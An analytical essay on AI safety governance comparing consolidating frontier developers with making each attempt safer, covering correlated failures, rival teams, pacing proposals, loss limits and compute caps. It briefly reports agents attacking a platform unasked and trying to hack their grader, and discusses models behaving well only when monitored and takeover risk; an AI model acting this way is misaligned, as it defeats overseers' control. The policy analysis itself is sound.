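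Rivals with the same blind spots are less useful as testers. In the earlier example, four rivals each had an independent 20% chance of discovering a hidden loyalty, which gave a 59% chance that at least one would find it. If there is a 50% chance that they all share one blind spot, and so find the loyalty or miss it together, the figure falls to about 40%, which is still twice the chance of a single tester.

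Developers increasingly use AI models as the testers. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of the AI judges they examined gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether the same claims were true. If each model wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

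p² + ρp(1 − p)

Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers used one method of reading the models' internal activity. If each model's error rate (p) is 10%, that reduces shared errors from 4.2% of false claims to 3.3%. Two models from the same family would do just as well if each had an error rate of 8%. In the experiments, mixing families slightly lowered shared errors with one method of reading internal activity and slightly raised them with another. A merged project that built more accurate checkers could therefore make up for losing today's modest variety, at least on questions like these.

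### One supplier's fault

The outage of July 2024 shows the danger of too many organizations relying on one supplier's product. On 19 July CrowdStrike, an American company whose software monitors customers' computers for attacks, sent a faulty update to Windows machines around the world. The update made them crash, and many could not restart properly. Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the organizations affected included airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters.

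CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then computers had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company had checked the update, but a bug in its checking tool let the faulty file through. The update did not crash Macs, Linux computers, or Windows machines running a competitor's security software.

AI is already concentrated enough for something similar to happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, and warns that a flaw that one of them introduces could quickly reach every application built on its models. Running more copies of the same model does not help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that faults average out across a large group of AI agents if each runs its own model, but a fault in a shared model reaches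 all of them together.

Suppose five models each run a fifth of a country's important services, and each has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. On average, 5% of services fail each year, the same as if one model with that chance of a fault ran them all. But with one model, there is a 5% chance that everything fails in the same year. With five independent models that chance is almost zero, and if c is 0.5 it is 2.5%. Five models produce more frequent but smaller failures, and while one is down the others can take over some of its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that separately built models may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways.

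CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong with its update. A misaligned model that was waiting for an opportunity would be worse in this respect because it would give no warning, and all its copies might act together. Releasing updates gradually, as CrowdStrike has promised to do, catches a fault that appears early but not one that a model hides.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest licensing several companies to adapt a central project's model. This would not remove the danger of simultaneous failures, because every product could inherit a flaw from the project's pre-training.

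### Rival teams inside one project

A single owner can run competing teams. In 1952 the American government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two laboratories still review each other's work. A central AI project could likewise have two or three teams with separate models and leaders.

Putting teams in separate offices would not be enough, because Knight and Leveson's programmers worked apart and still made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for causes that could break several components together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to produce variety.

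For AI, teams would have to differ in the things most likely to cause a shared failure. They could use different training data and model designs, avoid training on one another's outputs, and choose alignment methods that fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai recommend combining debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, with changes to a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. They consider seven conditions under which alignment methods could fail. In their analysis, both methods clearly fail under only one of these, when alignment training carries over badly to new situations. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice on the most capable models.

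Using AI to create the variety could defeat the purpose. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and people are experimenting with N-version programming again. But if one model writes all the versions, they will probably share its weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about security, saying that if a model tends to miss a flaw while writing software, it also tends to miss that flaw when reviewing or attacking the software.

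The teams would also need a reason to criticise one another, because finding a fault in a colleague's model may delay the whole project. The project could reward such discoveries, give each team a budget that other teams' managers cannot cut, and let the teams report to a board with the power to stop a run. It could also measure independence by giving all the models the same difficult tests and counting how often they fail together. Chen's results suggest counting shared failures across the whole group as well as in pairs.

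A serious drawback of rival teams is that each team that trains a model beyond the critical level makes a critical attempt. In the example with c at 0.5, five such attempts would bring the total risk back to 14%, the same as if the companies had never merged. It would be safer for the teams to vary their methods on weaker models, then let one team make the attempt while the others inspect it. If the four inspecting teams together had a 40% chance of catching a fatal flaw, and the project always stopped and fixed what they found, the risk of that attempt would fall from 5% to 3%.

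The same arrangement could work without a merger. A licensing office could allow one company at a time to make a critical attempt, provided its competitors inspect the model first. The inspectors would keep their own staff, methods and commercial reasons to find fault, but the company would have to show its most valuable secrets to competitors who want to copy them.

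## Making each attempt safer instead of making fewer

The main alternative to consolidation is to keep several developers and reduce the risk of each attempt. This avoids leaving one organisation with the only powerful AI and preserves competitors who can test one another's models. But each attempt has to be safe enough to offset the risk of making more of them.

### How much safer each attempt must be

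Five independent attempts are together as safe as a single attempt at 5% if the risk p of each one satisfies

1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1%, so developers would have to cut the risk of each attempt to about a fifth of what it was. The table gives the target for other numbers of attempts. The last column uses the earlier model of shared causes with c = 0.5, which means a 50% chance that all the attempts succeed or fail together.

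| Attempts | Risk per attempt that matches one attempt at 5%, if independent | The same, with c at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 0.5% |

When attempts share causes of failure, each extra attempt adds less risk, so the target is easier to reach. Even so, if all 20 of today's frontier developers went ahead, each attempt would have to be 10 to 20 times safer.

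The comparison keeps the merged project's risk at 5%, but the same safety methods would presumably work there too, and one attempt at 1% is safer than five. Merging developers therefore conflicts with improving their methods mainly if companies need rivals to improve.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on rivals. For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

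This account comes from a chief executive with an interest in the story, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that outsiders can see. It is less likely to spread practices that slow a company down and that recruits wouldn't notice. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may praise a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

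Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead on safety, so it draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race on safety, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. The second point matters because if the leader's own risk is 3% and four rivals match it perfectly, the total risk is 14%, well above the 5% risk of a single attempt.

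### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow the whole industry as well as set it a good example. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet.

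He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two before the critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.
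2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei accepts that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, mainly China, as far as they can verify it. Amodei would keep export controls on chips in the meantime.

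Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Embedded evaluators could be especially useful for critical attempts because they can see a model months before its release. But if they can only report a danger, someone else still has to stop the work.

The November essay proposes filling that gap by law. According to Parekh, government testers or licensed outsiders could block internal training as well as releases. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. They could not train or deploy a model above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

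The essay also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety and security research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

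If a company finishes a stronger model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps each model out of capability research for about a sixth of its time as the company's best, and a 90-day wait keeps it out for all of it. The older model would still be helping with that research, so even the longer wait would slow the process of AI models helping to develop stronger ones but not stop it.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. They still set Anthropic back against its competitors, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

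### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
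2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Several layers can greatly reduce risk if they fail for different reasons. If each of the first three had an independent 50% chance of missing a fatal flaw, all three would miss it one time in eight, and a 5% risk would fall to about 0.6%. But only the first layer examines the model, while the next two examine the company's controls. An auditor could find that a monitor works as designed even though a model has learned to behave well whenever it is monitored. The real risk is therefore probably much closer to 5%.

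The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei afterwards told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. The four layers also don't limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may advance. The signatories did promise to develop common standards, which could include limits on pretraining loss.

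### Limits based on pretraining loss

If a model gives the N correct tokens of an unseen text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its pretraining loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that new abilities come mainly from reductions in a model's loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as its predictions improve. He proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

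A loss limit avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that a more efficient algorithm can produce a stronger pretrained model without exceeding the threshold. It would also have been timely, because the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since.

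Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rises from 49.7% to 50.7% over that range. OpenAI would cross the range in under seven weeks at its recent pace, compared with 11 months at its earlier pace. Any limit would therefore need precise measurements, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's test sample was small.

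Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. This seems fixable by measuring loss per character on a shared text.

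Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on capability, although their losses were roughly the same. A limit based on loss would encourage companies to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also find better training methods while they wait.

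OpenAI's record supports Kaplan. Its models' loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the company's progress in that time. A critical attempt could also happen without breaking such a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build a stronger AI despite the limit.

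Larsen and colleagues also show how a company could cheat. A very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, so it would be rated as very weak. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and try to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a flawed standard would slow progress somewhat and companies could improve it later. They would prefer the proposal to restrict research on better algorithms as well, to prevent a capability overhang.

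### Moving compute away from capability research

Another way to slow down is to limit how much computing power a company spends on making its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose starting with audited disclosure. For every job on its chips, a company would log who ran it, which chips it used and how long it ran. The company would convert the totals into a common unit, use people and AI to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish each category's share. An independent auditor would then check the published figures.

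Any work that improves capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also improved safety. Otherwise companies could relabel their capability research as safety research. Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary between the two is hard to define.

In their illustration, a company starts by using 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. After the change, it uses 19% for capability research, 51% for serving customers and 11% for other research. Companies might accept this more readily than a pause, because most of the chips they take from capability research would earn money.

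Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress that could follow once AI automates AI research) by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Reducing research's share of compute from 64% to 15% cuts research compute about fourfold. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, research compute returns to its old level after about a year.

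They say a one-year delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to prepare a lasting regime such as Plan A, which has a joint US–Chinese ceiling. If alignment research halved the risk of each attempt every year (an invented rate), a one-year delay would reduce the total risk from five attempts, each starting at 5%, to 12%. Reducing that total to 5%, the risk of a single attempt without delay, would take a little over two years.

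### The least careful developer

If four of five developers reach the 1% target and the fifth stays at 5%, the total risk is 8.7%. If the fifth developer's risk is 10%, the total is 13.5%. The total cannot fall below the risk of the least careful developer, however safe the others become. A merger or a refused licence can remove such a developer, while the good example of others might not persuade it to change.

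Six of the 20 frontier developers signed the Accord. Microsoft, Amazon, Thinking Machines Lab, Mistral and the ten Chinese developers did not. If all nine American developers each cut their risk from 5% to 1% while the other 11 stayed at 5%, the total risk would fall from 64% to 48%. Merging the nine into one project with a single attempt at 5% would lower the total to 46%, so making American attempts much safer could achieve nearly as much as a merger. Either approach would do little to reduce the risk from Chinese developers unless they changed too.

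A company that voluntarily waits 60 to 90 days could also lose its lead to one that does not. Audited compute disclosures would help, because a company could see that its rivals were slowing down too. A law would help more, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes legislation in Congress as largely stalled. That could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist.

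### When common limits become central control

Somebody has to set and enforce limits strict enough to hold back the least careful developer. Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies obey a loss limit, and point out that Pachocki does not name one. If the companies set the limits themselves, the leader will strongly influence the rules that the companies behind it must obey. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

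If a government sets the limits, it gains a veto over every critical attempt, which is centralisation by Scher's definition but not by Hadshar and Davidson's. A strict common limit can reduce the number of critical attempts as much as a monopoly can, since nobody makes one while the limit stays below the critical level.

When the limit rises, a single project would make one attempt, but under a common limit several developers could be waiting just below it, all relying on the same milestone as proof that going further was safe. If the new monitoring method had a hidden fault, it could mislead all of them within weeks of one another.
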